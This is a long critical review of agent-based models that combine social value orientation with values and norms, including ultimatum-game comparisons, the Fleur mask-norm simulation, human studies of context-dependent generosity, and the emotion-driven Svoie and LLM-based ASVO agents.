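Researchers have tested few of these designs against human data. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared four kinds of agent with people playing the ultimatum game, using 5,950 demands and replies from earlier experiments. A demand is the share of 1,000 points that the proposer wants to keep.

The value-based agents weigh wealth against fairness, and they differ in which matters more to them. Fairness is highest at an equal split. A responder compares the offer with a rejection, which counts as no wealth but full fairness. The norm-based agents do what others seem to expect. A proposer aims halfway between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted, while a responder rejects anything above the average demand it has seen. A third kind wants only money and learns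 from experience. For people's first round, the results were:

| | Average demand | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Money only, with learning | 551 | 60% |
| Values | 561 | 82% |
| Norms | 494 | 50% |

Agents that acted on values alone closely matched people's demands and acceptance rate. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mercuur and colleagues chose the average and spread of the agents' priorities to bring these two figures as close as possible to the human ones. The other agents' failures are more informative. Money-only agents made human-like demands only when responders rejected offers far more often than people do. Norm-based agents could match human demands from some starting points, but their acceptance rate always ended up near 50% or 100%.

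Over ten rounds, people's demands gradually rose. Value-based agents can't reproduce this because they never change. Norm-based proposers followed the human trend well, but norm-based responders began rejecting about half of all demands after the first round. In the fourth kind of society, which mixed the two types of agent, no single mixture matched people in every round, although one with about 10 norm-based agents out of 32 came close in most of them. Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable while norms let it change gradually.

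An agent that values an equal split has a social preference, one about how its own outcome compares with someone else's. Mercuur and colleagues let that preference differ between agents. So the part of their model that best explained first-round play, which they call a value, looks much like what Tzeng and colleagues said was missing. However, it isn't SVO as the formula defines it. People rejected about one demand in five, but rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so under the formula no one who puts zero or positive weight on the other's payoff would ever do it.

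### Reading motives from choices

If values and norms both shape what someone does, can an observer tell how much each contributes? Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, put both into the same agent. Its demand in the ultimatum game is a weighted average, much like the score in Verhagen's model:

demand = v × (demand its values favour) + (1 − v) × (demand the norm favours)

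A second program uses the demands to estimate v and the agent's balance between wealth and fairness, but different combinations of the two can produce the same demand. In a made-up example, the norm favours 600 and the agent demands 580. Its values might favour 560, with v at one half, or 570, with v at two thirds. If the norm then moves to 660, the agent demands 610 in the first case and 600 in the second, so an observer can distinguish the two cases only once the norm has moved.

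When the program watched up to four rounds, an average of 69 different settings explained the agent's behaviour equally well. With more rounds, it found a unique setting in only about 60% of cases. After ten rounds, the figure was 57%. It rose to 87% when the program played about eight more rounds as the responder, choosing replies to shift the agent's idea of the norm. It rose to 84% when the program instead asked what the agent would have demanded if an earlier reply had been different, which took about two questions. When the program could set the norm directly to any level, the figure was 97%.

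These are best-case results. The program knew the exact formula behind the demands, and an observer who also had to guess the formula would do worse. The agents were simulations, and their behavior didn't fully match that of people. By the tenth round they demanded 647 on average, while real players demanded 584. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also point out that people may struggle to imagine what they would have done in a particular past round.

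### What would separate the explanations?

To find out why Felix wears a mask, an experimenter has to change the norm while keeping Elliot's risk the same, and change the risk while keeping the norm the same. If each motive is strong enough to make Felix wear a mask in the original case, the explanations predict:

| Explanation | Norm, Elliot at risk | Norm, Elliot immune | No norm, Elliot at risk |
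|---|---|---|---|
| Felix follows rules as such | Mask | Mask | No mask |
| Bicchieri's formula | Mask | No mask | No mask |
| Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory | Mask | No mask | Mask |
| Felix cares about Elliot | Mask | No mask | Mask |

"No norm" here means that the authorities have withdrawn the rule and Felix believes that nobody expects a mask. The last two rows are the same because Kimbrough and Vostroknutov derive what is appropriate from the outcomes, so repealing a rule doesn't remove their norm. An experimenter could separate those two rows by changing the menu, as List did. Even then, a concern for others that varies freely with the situation could explain any result after the fact. That explanation becomes testable only if researchers measure the concern in one setting and use it to predict choices in another.

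An SVO test alone can't separate kindness from obedience to a norm, because dividing points with a stranger may itself bring a norm of sharing to mind, and a high angle could reflect either. Researchers would also need a measure of norm-following from a task in which nobody else gains or loses, and people's reports of what others expect. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe earlier work of theirs that partly did this, finding that people with a stronger general propensity to follow norms were also readier to reject low offers in the ultimatum game. If SVO still predicted who wears a mask among people with the same propensity to follow norms and the same beliefs about the norm, an agent without it would be missing something relevant to that decision.

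## What changes when social value orientation is added to a normative agent?

Fleur provides part of that test in simulation. To find out how SVO affects compliance with norms, Tzeng and colleagues gave every agent the same mask norm and sanctions, then compared societies whose agents put different weights on their partners' outcomes.

### Inside a Fleur agent

Fleur extends the BDI design and has four parts. The cognitive model holds the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions, personal preferences and SVO angle. The world model holds general knowledge and the current context. In Felix's case, the knowledge is that there is a pandemic, and the context is that he is infected and Elliot is not. The social model holds the society's values, such as fairness. It also works out the consequences of keeping or breaking a norm, and later checks whether the norm was kept or broken. The decision module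 chooses the action. In a 2023 dissertation, Tzeng added an emotion model, which produces a positive or negative feeling when the agent keeps or breaks a norm, but reported the same results.

Fleur applies the angle through the cosine formula, so a 45° agent favors the largest total, regardless of how it is split. Tzeng and colleagues credit the reward angle to McKee and colleagues, who use a different reward rule.

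The decision module uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. For each situation and action, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the reward that the action will eventually bring. After each action it updates the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Tzeng (2023), in *Human Centricity and Norm Awareness in Cognitive Systems*, a presentation of the dissertation, gives 0.001 for α and 0.9 for γ. If all estimates start at zero and an action earns a reward of 1, its Q value rises only to 0.001, so an agent needs many encounters to learn.

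An encounter has six steps:

1. The agent pairs up with another agent.
2. It observes the situation, including its partner's apparent health and SVO angle, and forms beliefs.
3. It usually chooses the action with the highest Q, but sometimes tries one at random.
4. It acts and receives a reward.
5. It observes its partner again and checks whether a norm applies.
6. If one does, it sanctions its partner according to what each of them did.

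The agent's total reward has three components: the effects of its own act, weighted by its SVO; the effect of its partner's act on it; and its partner's emotional reaction.

### The mask game

The only choice is whether to wear a mask. These are the payoffs from one agent's choice, before any weighting by SVO:

| Agent | Partner | Mask: agent gets | Mask: partner gets | No mask: agent gets | No mask: partner gets |
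|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy | Infected | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Infected | Healthy | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Infected | Infected | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The effect of an agent's mask doesn't depend on whether its partner wears one. This makes the game simpler than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent has to guess its partner's choice only to anticipate the sanction. Tzeng and colleagues also give no rule for how the disease spreads, so the −1 seems to represent the harm of infection.

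40% of agents like wearing masks, 40% dislike it and the rest don't mind. An agent gains 0.5 when it acts on its preference and nothing when it acts against that preference.

The sanctions are odd because two agents without masks reward each other, although Tzeng and colleagues write that agents who break the norm receive negative emotions. An agent wearing a mask gives its partner 0.1 for wearing one and −0.1 for not wearing one. An agent without a mask gives nothing to a partner who wears one and 0.1 to a partner who doesn't. The sanctions favour wearing a mask only if more than a third of an agent's potential partners wear one. Below that level, they would help sustain a norm of not wearing masks.

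### Felix infected, Felix healthy

Suppose that Felix is infected, dislikes masks and meets Elliot, who is healthy. If he wears a mask, he gets 0 and Elliot gets 1. If he doesn't, he gets 0.5 for following his preference and Elliot gets −1. Leaving sanctions aside, and treating the 0.5 as part of Felix's own payoff, the formula gives:

- mask: sin θ
- no mask: 0.5 × cos θ − sin θ

Felix wears the mask if 2 × sin θ is greater than 0.5 × cos θ, which means that tan θ must be above 0.25 and θ above about 14°. For the four types in the experiment, the scores are:

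| Type | θ | Mask | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Individualistic | 0° | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Competitive | −45° | −0.71 | 1.06 |

Once the agents have learned the game, no sanction can change what any of the four types does in this situation. Elliot's reaction lowers Felix's threshold to about 8.5° if Elliot wears a mask and raises it to about 17° if he doesn't, but no agent in the experiment has an angle between those two figures.

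Now suppose that Felix is healthy and Elliot is infected. Wearing a mask gives Felix 1 and going without gives him −1, while Elliot gets 0 either way. Felix's score is therefore cos θ with a mask and −cos θ without. An individualist has a strong reason to wear a mask, and so do prosocial and competitive agents, which both score 0.71 with a mask and −0.71 without. A pure altruist (θ = 90°) scores 0 either way, so its SVO gives it no reason to wear one.

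Real altruists would presumably protect themselves, if only to avoid infecting someone else later. In the game, catching the disease doesn't make an agent a danger to anyone, so an agent that cares only about others lacks this reason to protect itself. Making agents care only about others is therefore not the surest way to get them to follow this norm, even though the norm exists largely to protect others.

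### Five societies

Tzeng and colleagues ran five societies of 40 agents each. Four contained a single type of agent, and the fifth had ten agents of each type. They trained the agents for 500,000 episodes and averaged the results over 100 more. Compliance is the percentage of agents that follow the mask norm. Tzeng and colleagues define social experience as the agents' total payoff, but the figures are evidently averages. The last column gives the percentage of agents whose own preference about masks went unmet. They call the individualistic society "Selfish".

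| Society | Compliance | Social experience | Preference unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 70.25% | 0.566 | 32.3% |
| Altruistic | 69.70% | 0.554 | 33.4% |
| Selfish | 65.10% | 0.470 | 26.9% |
| Mixed | 63.40% | 0.448 | 29.6% |
| Competitive | 54.08% | 0.221 | 28.9% |

Agents that cared about their partners followed the norm more often and received higher payoffs, but they also acted against their own preferences more often. The competitive society had much lower compliance and payoffs than the others. Compliance was 11 points lower among competitive agents than among selfish ones, a difference about twice as large as the gain from selfish to prosocial agents.

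Tzeng and colleagues were struck by how closely the mixed society resembled the selfish one, although half its members were altruistic or prosocial. They attribute this to the quarter who were competitive. The averages across the four uniform societies support this explanation. They are 64.8% for compliance, 0.453 for social experience and 30.4% for unmet preferences, and the mixed society is close to all three. Mixing the types seems to have had almost no effect of its own, which makes sense in a game where one agent's choice doesn't change what another's mask achieves. It also suggests that the agents made little use of their partners' SVO angles, although they could observe them.

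### How much did SVO contribute?

Tzeng and colleagues predicted that a society with prosocial or altruistic agents would comply more than one without them, but they tested every result against the mixed society, which contains both kinds. In the relevant comparison, the prosocial society complied about five percentage points more than the selfish one, but they report no significance test for that difference.

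Such a test would probably have found a significant difference. The published effect sizes imply that compliance in the mixed society had a standard deviation of about 9.5 points across the test episodes. If the other societies varied as much, chance would rarely produce a five-point gap over 100 episodes. But these episodes seem to involve the same trained agents each time, and Tzeng and colleagues don't mention retraining any society from scratch, so the test would not show whether a second set of prosocial agents would learn the same habits.

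The size of the lead also depends heavily on the payoffs. Perfect prosocial and selfish players would behave differently only when an infected agent that dislikes masks meets a healthy partner. With random pairing, on average no more than a quarter of agents can be infected and facing a healthy partner, and only 40% of those dislike masks. The lead could therefore hardly exceed 10 points, however strong the agents' prosocial preferences, so a five-point lead is large, at about half the maximum.

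One can nearly reproduce the result by hand. Tzeng and colleagues don't say what share of agents were infected, but if it was 13%, the calculation goes as follows. Selfish agents would all wear masks with infected partners, to protect themselves. With healthy partners, 60% would wear them, namely those that like masks and those that don't mind them and respond to sanctions. That gives about 65% compliance. Prosocial agents would do the same, except that infected agents that dislike masks would also wear them with healthy partners, raising compliance to just under 70%. The 13% was chosen to fit the first figure, so only the second can serve as a check on the calculation. Still, the designers seem to have learned little from the simulation that they couldn't have worked out from the payoff table.

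The same exercise suggests that fewer preferences should go unmet than reported. Perfectly selfish agents would act against a dislike of masks only to protect themselves, which would affect about 5% of the society, but the reported figure is 26.9%. The measure may be counting the 20% of agents with no preference as unsatisfied, because they never collect the 0.5. If so, about 7% of selfish agents and 12% of prosocial ones acted against a preference.

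Two of the measures are also less informative than they look. Compliance includes masks that two healthy agents wear for each other, which protect nobody. A better measure would be how often infected agents wear masks with healthy partners. Tzeng and colleagues also don't say whether they calculated social experience by adding up payoffs before or after weighting them by SVO. If they added them up after weighting, an infected altruist that protects a healthy partner adds 2 to the total, 1 for the partner and 1 for its own satisfaction, while an individualist that does the same adds 1. Caring societies would then score higher even if agents in every society behaved identically.

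### A norm that was there from the start

Tzeng and colleagues say in their abstract that including SVO enables "robust norm emergence", but their experiment doesn't show this. The authorities announce the mask rule before the simulation begins, and every agent knows about it. In a presentation, Tzeng calls it a "prescriptive norm", meaning one that tells people what to do. The agents learn whether to comply with an imposed rule rather than arriving at one themselves.

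In the presentation, a norm emerges when a majority choose the same action. By that standard, the norm emerged in all five societies, including the competitive one, so SVO wasn't needed. It emerged in none of them by the 90% standard that Woodgate and colleagues use. Tzeng's dissertation also uses 90% when it discusses isolation and vaccination norms in another simulation.

The claim that the norms are "robust" is no easier to support. Tzeng and colleagues cite an experiment by Szekely and colleagues in which robust norms are those that resist changes in risk. Tzeng and colleagues could have tested this in Fleur by making the disease milder or removing the sanctions after training. They changed nothing after training, so we don't know whether the prosocial society would have kept wearing masks.

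The study also had no society without the norm. It varied SVO but kept the rule and its sanctions the same, so we can't tell from the results how much of the compliance was due to the norm, or whether agents who care about others respond to a norm differently. Four societies would be enough for a first test: selfish and prosocial agents, each with and without the sanctions.

The presentation also suggests that policymakers could use sanctions to motivate selfish and competitive agents, but in this game the sanctions would have to be much larger. A partner's reaction makes wearing a mask worth at most 0.2 more than going without. An infected selfish agent that dislikes masks needs more than 0.5 to wear one for a healthy partner, and a competitive agent needs nearly 1.8. The sanctions that suffice for indifferent agents would therefore have to be about nine times as strong to get competitive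 agents to wear masks.

### Do considerate people wear masks?

Tzeng and colleagues used no human data, and the evidence from studies of people during the pandemic is mixed on the link Fleur assumes. *Predictors and motives for mask-wearing behavior and vaccination intention* cites earlier research in which prosocial orientation was one of the strongest predictors of mask wearing. But in *Personality traits explain levels of norm compliance during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study in Russia and Switzerland, people who cooperated more in an economic game did not report following mask rules more closely.

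In *When face masks signal social identity* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and colleagues, 2021), 615 Americans played the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the experiment didn't draw attention to masks, mask wearers cooperated no more than non-wearers. When players knew whether their partner wore a mask, both groups favoured their own group. Non-wearers were 23 percentage points less likely than wearers to cooperate with a partner who wore a mask, and 26 points more likely to cooperate with one who didn't.

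The negative results don't refute Fleur, because cooperation in a game is only loosely related to SVO, and when masks are compulsory, considerate and inconsiderate people may both wear one. But the results do suggest that a mask can signal whose side someone is on, which a single weight on other people's outcomes can't represent. Fleur comes closest to representing this in its sanctions table, where agents without masks reward one another.

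Another mismatch is in Fleur's favour. *Predictors and motives* points out that the cloth masks most people wore early in the pandemic mainly protected others and did little for the wearer. In the mask game, a mask protects a healthy wearer as much as it protects a healthy partner, so selfish agents have a good reason to comply. If masks in the game protected only other people, selfish agents would have less reason to wear them, and the gap between the selfish and prosocial societies would probably be wider than five points.

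### What Fleur added

Tzeng and colleagues list three threats to the validity of their results. The first is that agents have few actions to choose from, and different actions can have the same payoff, as when two healthy agents meet. The second is that they studied a simulation rather than real societies. The third is that interactions follow a fixed pattern, which they tried to offset by pairing agents at random. Their Exanna simulation did more to vary interactions, with agents that move between five places and belong to circles of 40 relatives, colleagues or friends, but it left out SVO.

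The list leaves out the problems that matter most for the claim about SVO: the choice of comparison, the norm that was there from the start, the visible orientations and the fixed angles. It also omits the use of a single scenario, which limits the results as much as the small set of actions does.

Of the three things that earlier normative agents might have lacked, Fleur clearly supplies one, a weight on others' outcomes that differs between individuals. Other designs concerned with norms also considered others' outcomes. Tzeng's dissertation adds to the related work a 2022 framework by Mashayekhi and colleagues that models agents' guilt about unequal outcomes. The dissertation also defines the "empathy" in Fleur's comparison table as the ability to consider others' gain, an ability the table credits to three earlier designs. Fleur's addition is an explicit, adjustable number for each agent,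 taken from a scale that psychologists also use.

However, half the agents in the experiment's mixed society are altruistic or competitive, and both types are rare among people who take SVO tests. If a mixed society's compliance is simply the average of its types' compliance, a society with the proportions found in the first trial of the Slider Measure would comply about 68% of the time, closer to the prosocial society than to the mixed one. Tzeng and colleagues name unequal mixes of SVO as future work, and the dissertation adds real-world data.

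Fleur only partly explains how concern for others combines with a norm, because the experiment never tests whether simply adding the two is right.

Social value orientation gives an agent a fixed weight for others' outcomes, whatever the context. Felix would give Elliot's health the same weight if Elliot were his brother or had just coughed on him. *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri, 2023) relaxed this assumption by letting agents depart from their usual orientation after good or bad results.

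## Does concern for others change with the situation?

A fixed angle like Fleur's is reasonable if SVO is a stable personality trait, as many psychologists believe. Other research suggests that people's concern for others varies with who the other person is, what that person has done, what has just happened and how the choice is worded.

### The case for a stable trait

The main evidence for a trait comes from asking people the same questions repeatedly. In their six-month Dutch panel, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues found an intra-class correlation of 0.78 among people who took part every month. This means that lasting differences between people accounted for roughly 78% of the variation in angles. The average person's angle moved by about 4° from one month to the next, and about 12% of people changed category. (The published average is 3.4°, but it seems to count the first month, which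 had no earlier month to compare with, as a change of zero.)

Concern for others can also persist through political conflict. Böhm, Fleiß and Rybnicek (2021), in *On the Stability of Social Preferences in Inter-Group Conflict*, measured people's preferences towards their own group and an opposing one a week before an election, a week after it and three months later. The preferences were largely stable. They varied more once the conflict had become less prominent, and preferences towards people's own group varied more than those towards the opposing group.

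People's prosocial behaviour is less stable over time than their descriptions of themselves. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* includes a comparison group of 90 people who received no training and took the same tests four times. The correlation between the first and last tests was 0.80 for self-reported kindness, 0.48 for altruistically motivated behaviour and 0.27 for norm-motivated behaviour. In this group, altruism was therefore more trait-like than following norms, though neither was very stable.

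The Dutch panel is limited evidence that context doesn't matter, because every question in it was about a random, unnamed person and the situation never changed. The results show that people treat the same kind of stranger consistently, but Felix could do that and still treat his brother quite differently.

### Friends, strangers and adversaries

Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, had 38 non-autistic and 37 autistic adults complete the Slider Measure six times, each time with a different recipient in mind. Participants imagined a line on which the person they felt closest to was at 1 and a complete stranger at 100. They couldn't choose anyone who shared their home or bank account. A computer paid out 12 randomly selected choices, so generosity could cost real money. The average angles were:

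| Recipient's distance | Non-autistic adults | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest person) | 40.5° | 39.6° |
| 5 | 30.6° | 35.7° |
| 10 | 26.7° | 31.9° |
| 20 | 21.3° | 28.2° |
| 50 (someone whose name they had forgotten) | 7.8° | 20.4° |
| 100 (complete stranger) | 6.0° | 15.3° |

The average non-autistic participant was prosocial towards close friends and individualistic towards strangers. The angle dropped by about 34° between the two, roughly twice the standard deviation between people at any one distance. Autistic participants' concern fell less steeply, so people may differ in how much relationships matter to them as well as in how much they care overall. Only six of the 75 participants had the same angle for everyone, as a Fleur agent does.

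The test may exaggerate the drop from best friend to stranger, because people who answer for both in one sitting may feel that they ought to distinguish between them. The non-autistic group gave strangers only 6°, while the Dutch panel gave an unnamed person 28° on average. That gap may also arise because the samples differed and the Dutch points were hypothetical.

Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, found an even wider range when they included adversaries. They measured λ, the weight on another person's outcome relative to one's own, with a new slider:

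- own payoff = 70 − 11.25x²
- other's payoff = 50 + 22.5x

The new slider's position, x, runs from −2 to 2. At position x, giving the other person one more point reduces one's own payoff by about x points, so someone who maximises own payoff + λ × other's payoff, where λ is the weight on the other's payoff, stops where x equals λ. Reading λ from the stopping position fixes a problem with the Slider Measure, which can give the same score to people with quite different weights. The new slider also has a bias, because many people stopped at 0.667, where the two payoffs are equal.

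Thirty people in the first experiment ranked ten acquaintances by closeness, including two adversaries, and divided hypothetical points with each. The average λ was 0.86 for the closest person and −0.86 for the most distant, so on average people valued the closest person's gain almost as much as their own and would have given up nearly a point to take one from the most distant. Qi and colleagues argue that λ and SVO are fundamentally the same quantity, and that researchers happened to measure SVO towards unidentified people and λ towards particular ones.

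Kindness to friends could be self-interested, because friends can return favours. *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks* (Leider, Möbius and colleagues, 2009) separated this motive from altruism, using online experiments in large real-world social networks. People gave friends 52% more than random strangers. The prospect of future interaction added a further 24% when giving increased the total payoff. So most of the extra generosity didn't depend on expecting anything back.

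The trait still mattered in a companion experiment, *What Do We Expect from Our Friends?* (2009), where people who gave more to an unnamed recipient also gave more to named ones. Recipients correctly expected friends to give more than strangers, but they couldn't tell which people were generous in general. Fleur agents, by contrast, can see each partner's SVO but have no friends.

### What the other person has done

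Felix might also care less about Elliot after learning that Elliot is selfish. *Reciprocity as an individual difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) tested this with 148 people. Each completed the Slider Measure for an unknown person, then again for four real people whose earlier choices they had seen. For example, one of the four had kept 85 points and given 15, while another had given both sides 85. The four hadn't known that anyone would see their choices, so they had no reason to pretend to be kind.

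| Recipient | Average angle |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1° |
| Competitive | 12.4° |
| Individualistic | 17.7° |
| Prosocial | 28.7° |
| Altruistic | 28.5° |

On average, participants would give up 0.42 points for an unknown person to get one more point, compared with 0.25 for a competitive person and 0.58 for a prosocial one. People mostly shifted when the other person's orientation differed from their own, and about a tenth never shifted. Participants' baseline angle didn't predict how strongly they reacted overall. Some of the movement must be noise, though, because nearly a quarter of participants became more generous towards the competitive person, which is hard to explain as reciprocity.

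An agent with a fixed angle can't reproduce these shifts, because the payoffs on the sliders were identical each time. But the experiment doesn't establish that participants' feelings changed, because they may have been following a norm of returning kindness. A formula like Bicchieri's could explain the same choices.

The wording of a choice can also matter. Instructions can describe dividing money as giving it to someone or taking it from them, even when the possible outcomes are identical, whereas John List's experiments added new options. According to *Charitable giving*, experiments on this wording have had mixed results. Some found that people left more for the recipient when the instructions described the choice as taking, others found no difference, and one found the effect only when the recipient belonged to the decision-maker's own group. *Language-based game theory in the age of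 artificial intelligence* treats such effects as a challenge to every model in which only the outcomes matter, including those of Fehr and Schmidt and of Charness and Rabin. Making the angle depend on the relationship wouldn't solve this, because rewording the question changes neither the outcomes nor the people involved.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. A retest correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, while Forbes and colleagues measured how much everyone's concern for others changes with the recipient. Felix can be consistently kinder to strangers than most people are, and still be kinder to his brother than to strangers. An agent that fits this evidence would need a baseline for each person, an adjustment for each relationship and a response to how others behave.

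### Agents that lose their temper

Collins and colleagues modelled a different influence, the emotions that follow success or failure. They drew on experiments with the ultimatum game, in which people often reject small offers. In one study, people rejected small amounts even when they didn't know how large the original sum was, and did so just as often when no other participant had made the split. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, that people reject small offers to punish unfairness. In another study, people who had spitefully rejected an offer were more likely to act spitefully towards someone new. Collins and colleagues call this "wounded pride", and invented a positive counterpart in which success makes an agent more generous.

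In their design, called Svoie, each agent has a permanent SVO: altruistic, cooperative or selfish. It also has an emotional state of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Reaching a goal moves the state up a step, and missing one moves it down. At 0 the agent follows its SVO. At 0.5 or −0.5 there is a 50% chance that an emotional policy takes over, and at 1 or −1 it always does. A happy agent tries to make the two players' scores as equal as possible, and an unhappy one tries to finish as far ahead as it can. (The formulas printed for making offers appear to be swapped. Taken literally, they would have happy agents seek the largest gap and unhappy ones the smallest.)

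The agents play Colored Trails, a negotiation game on a four-by-four board of coloured tiles. Each player gets four coloured chips and can move to a neighbouring tile by spending a chip of the same colour. One player proposes a swap of chips, and the other accepts or refuses. They then move as close to the goal as they can and play a second round with the roles reversed. The score for a round is:

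unused chips + 1.5 × chips used × (1 + g)

Here g is 1 if the player reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. A player who gets there with three chips and has one left scores 1 + 1.5 × 3 × 2 = 10. A player who spends two chips and gets stuck scores 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5, so one well-chosen swap can double a player's score.

Collins and colleagues simulated societies of 300 agents for 1,000 steps, pairing the agents at random each time, and averaged three runs. In the society with equal numbers of all three types, the average scores were:

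| | Fixed SVO | SVO and emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic agents | 9.27 | 14.02 |
| Cooperative agents | 16.53 | 15.73 |
| Selfish agents | 21.79 | 17.24 |
| All agents | 15.86 | 15.66 |
| Inequality | 0.324 | 0.085 |

When agents had emotions, inequality in their scores (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell by about three-quarters, while the small drop in the average score wasn't statistically significant. Without emotions, altruists had been giving away chips to selfish partners. Emotions made altruists drive harder bargains after repeated failure and made selfish agents fairer after repeated success.

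Emotions also sharply reduced inequality in three societies with only two types of agent each. Collins and colleagues had predicted that emotions would raise the average score too. Instead, the average fell significantly, by about 3%, when cooperative agents shared a society with either altruists or selfish agents, and it barely changed when altruists shared one with selfish agents.

Much of the equalising may have little to do with emotion. Suppose an agent has an even chance of reaching its goal in each round. In the long run it spends a fifth of its time in each of the five states, so it follows its own SVO in all decisions at 0 and half of those at 0.5 and −0.5, or 40% overall. The figure is lower if its chance of success is constant but better or worse than even. The rest of the time, altruistic and selfish agents use the same two emotional policies, which would bring their scores closer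 together whatever triggered the switch. Simulating a society whose agents switched policies equally often but at random would show how much the emotions contributed.

Svoie also responds to only one part of the context. An agent's mood depends on its goals and not on its partner, so a stranger who has just had an unlucky board and a friend who has just been cheated would behave the same way. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the emotional steps is arbitrary and that they didn't try to model people accurately.

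*Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, 2025), a doctoral summary, describes later work on "implicit responsibility", the tendency to help when doing so requires little sacrifice and carries little risk. In this work, agents that forage for food penalise themselves when they fail to give another agent such help. They learned the best cooperative strategy from less experience than ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. The designers had to write rules specific to the foraging game for when a responsibility arises, and Collins is looking for a more general measure. Implicit responsibility makes helping depend on the situation, but so would a fixed λ. An agent with a λ of 0.1 accepts a loss of 1 to spare someone a loss of 20, but not to spare them a loss of 5.

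### An angle that moves

In Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, the angle itself changes as the agent acts. Their design, ASVO, runs on a large language model, and each agent has a fixed personality: altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. Each personality has a range of permitted angles. At every step, the agent:

1. updates its beliefs from what it observes
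2. rates how well eight of its desires are being met, from 0 to 10, and estimates the same ratings for others, including people it can't see
3. calculates its current SVO angle
4. proposes several actions, predicts their effects and chooses one.

To get the angle, the agent first calculates a satisfaction score for itself and one for the others:

satisfaction = average of (current level − expected level) + δ

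angle = arctan(others' satisfaction / own satisfaction)

The program caps each difference at 4, and the constant δ keeps both scores positive. The agent then considers the actions that would keep the angle within its range and picks the one that most improves its own desires. If the angle has moved outside that range, the program adds a prompt that steers the agent back.

Suppose Felix and Elliot are students and Felix has a good set of lecture notes. The numbers here are invented, with δ set at 5:

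| Felix's action | Felix's average difference | Elliot's average difference | Satisfaction (Felix, Elliot) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the notes | 2 | −3 | 7, 2 | 15.9° |
| Study together | 1 | 0 | 6, 5 | 39.8° |
| Do Elliot's work for him | −3 | 2 | 2, 7 | 74.1° |

If Felix is prosocial and we use the Slider Measure's prosocial range of 22.45° to 57.15°, the only option he is allowed is studying together. If he were individualistic, he could keep the notes.

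However, the choice depends on δ, a constant that Lin and colleagues added to make the division work. If δ is 10 instead of 5, the satisfaction scores for keeping the notes become 12 and 7 and the angle rises to 30.3°. This is within the prosocial range, so prosocial Felix now keeps the notes because doing so benefits him more, even though nobody's desires have changed.

### Language models as judges

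Lin and colleagues tested ASVO in school, work and family settings. The school scenes were a shared dormitory, a classroom group and a class election. The work scenes were a two-person office, a project team and a departmental review. The family scenes were two siblings at home and an outing to a park. They compared ASVO with baselines including ReAct and BabyAGI, which plan towards goals; LLMob, which gives agents habits; and D2A, an earlier design with desires but no SVO.

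Four language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3) generated the behaviour, and the same four judged how natural and how human-like it was. The average scores, apparently out of five, for ASVO and two of the baselines, LLMob (the strongest overall) and D2A, were:

| Setting | Measure | LLMob | D2A | ASVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | Naturalness | 4.36 | 3.55 | 4.80 |
| School | Human-likeness | 3.94 | 3.26 | 4.82 |
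| Workplace | Naturalness | 3.54 | 3.15 | 4.82 |
| Workplace | Human-likeness | 3.18 | 2.86 | 4.05 |
| Family | Naturalness | 3.91 | 4.25 | 4.73 |
| Family | Human-likeness | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.95 |

ASVO scored highest on every comparison except naturalness in the family setting with Qwen3, where D2A scored 4.49 and ASVO 4.38. Scores stayed fairly stable with more agents. Average naturalness fell from 4.63 with four students to 4.42 with 32.

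Language models, rather than people, rated how human-like the behaviour was in these comparisons. A model might score an agent highly for acting like a textbook altruist, even though real altruists are less consistent. D2A is the closest comparison to ASVO without SVO, but the two differ in other ways, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of SVO. Lin and colleagues also report that agents' angles stayed within their ranges, which the program is designed to ensure.

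Cooperation changed with the scene, especially among altruistic agents. When every agent was altruistic, the share of cooperative actions rose from 15% in the dormitory to 56% in the class election. Among prosocial agents, it rose only from 22% to 28%. Altruists therefore cooperated less than prosocial agents in the dormitory, which is odd because Lin and colleagues expected close relationships and empathy to form there.

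### Is it still social value orientation?

ASVO's angle measures how satisfied each person is, while SVO measures how much weight one person gives to another's outcomes. The angle can easily change when that weight does not. If Elliot gets good news from home, his satisfaction rises and so does Felix's angle, although Felix has done nothing and cares no more about Elliot than before. If the angle passes the top of Felix's range, the program steers him back towards his own interests.

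An angle within the range also doesn't mean that Felix is giving Elliot any weight. In the example with δ at 5, suppose a fourth action gives Felix a satisfaction of 6.1 and Elliot 3. Its angle is 26.2°, so prosocial Felix may choose it. He does, because he gets 0.1 more than from studying together, even though Elliot gets 2 less. With the weights of an ordinary 45° agent, he would not make that trade.

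The formula also cannot represent competitive people as psychologists define them. A competitive person's SVO angle is negative, but the formula always gives an angle between 0° and 90° because both satisfaction scores are positive. The range that ASVO assigns to competitive agents must therefore mean something else, such as being much better off than everyone around them.

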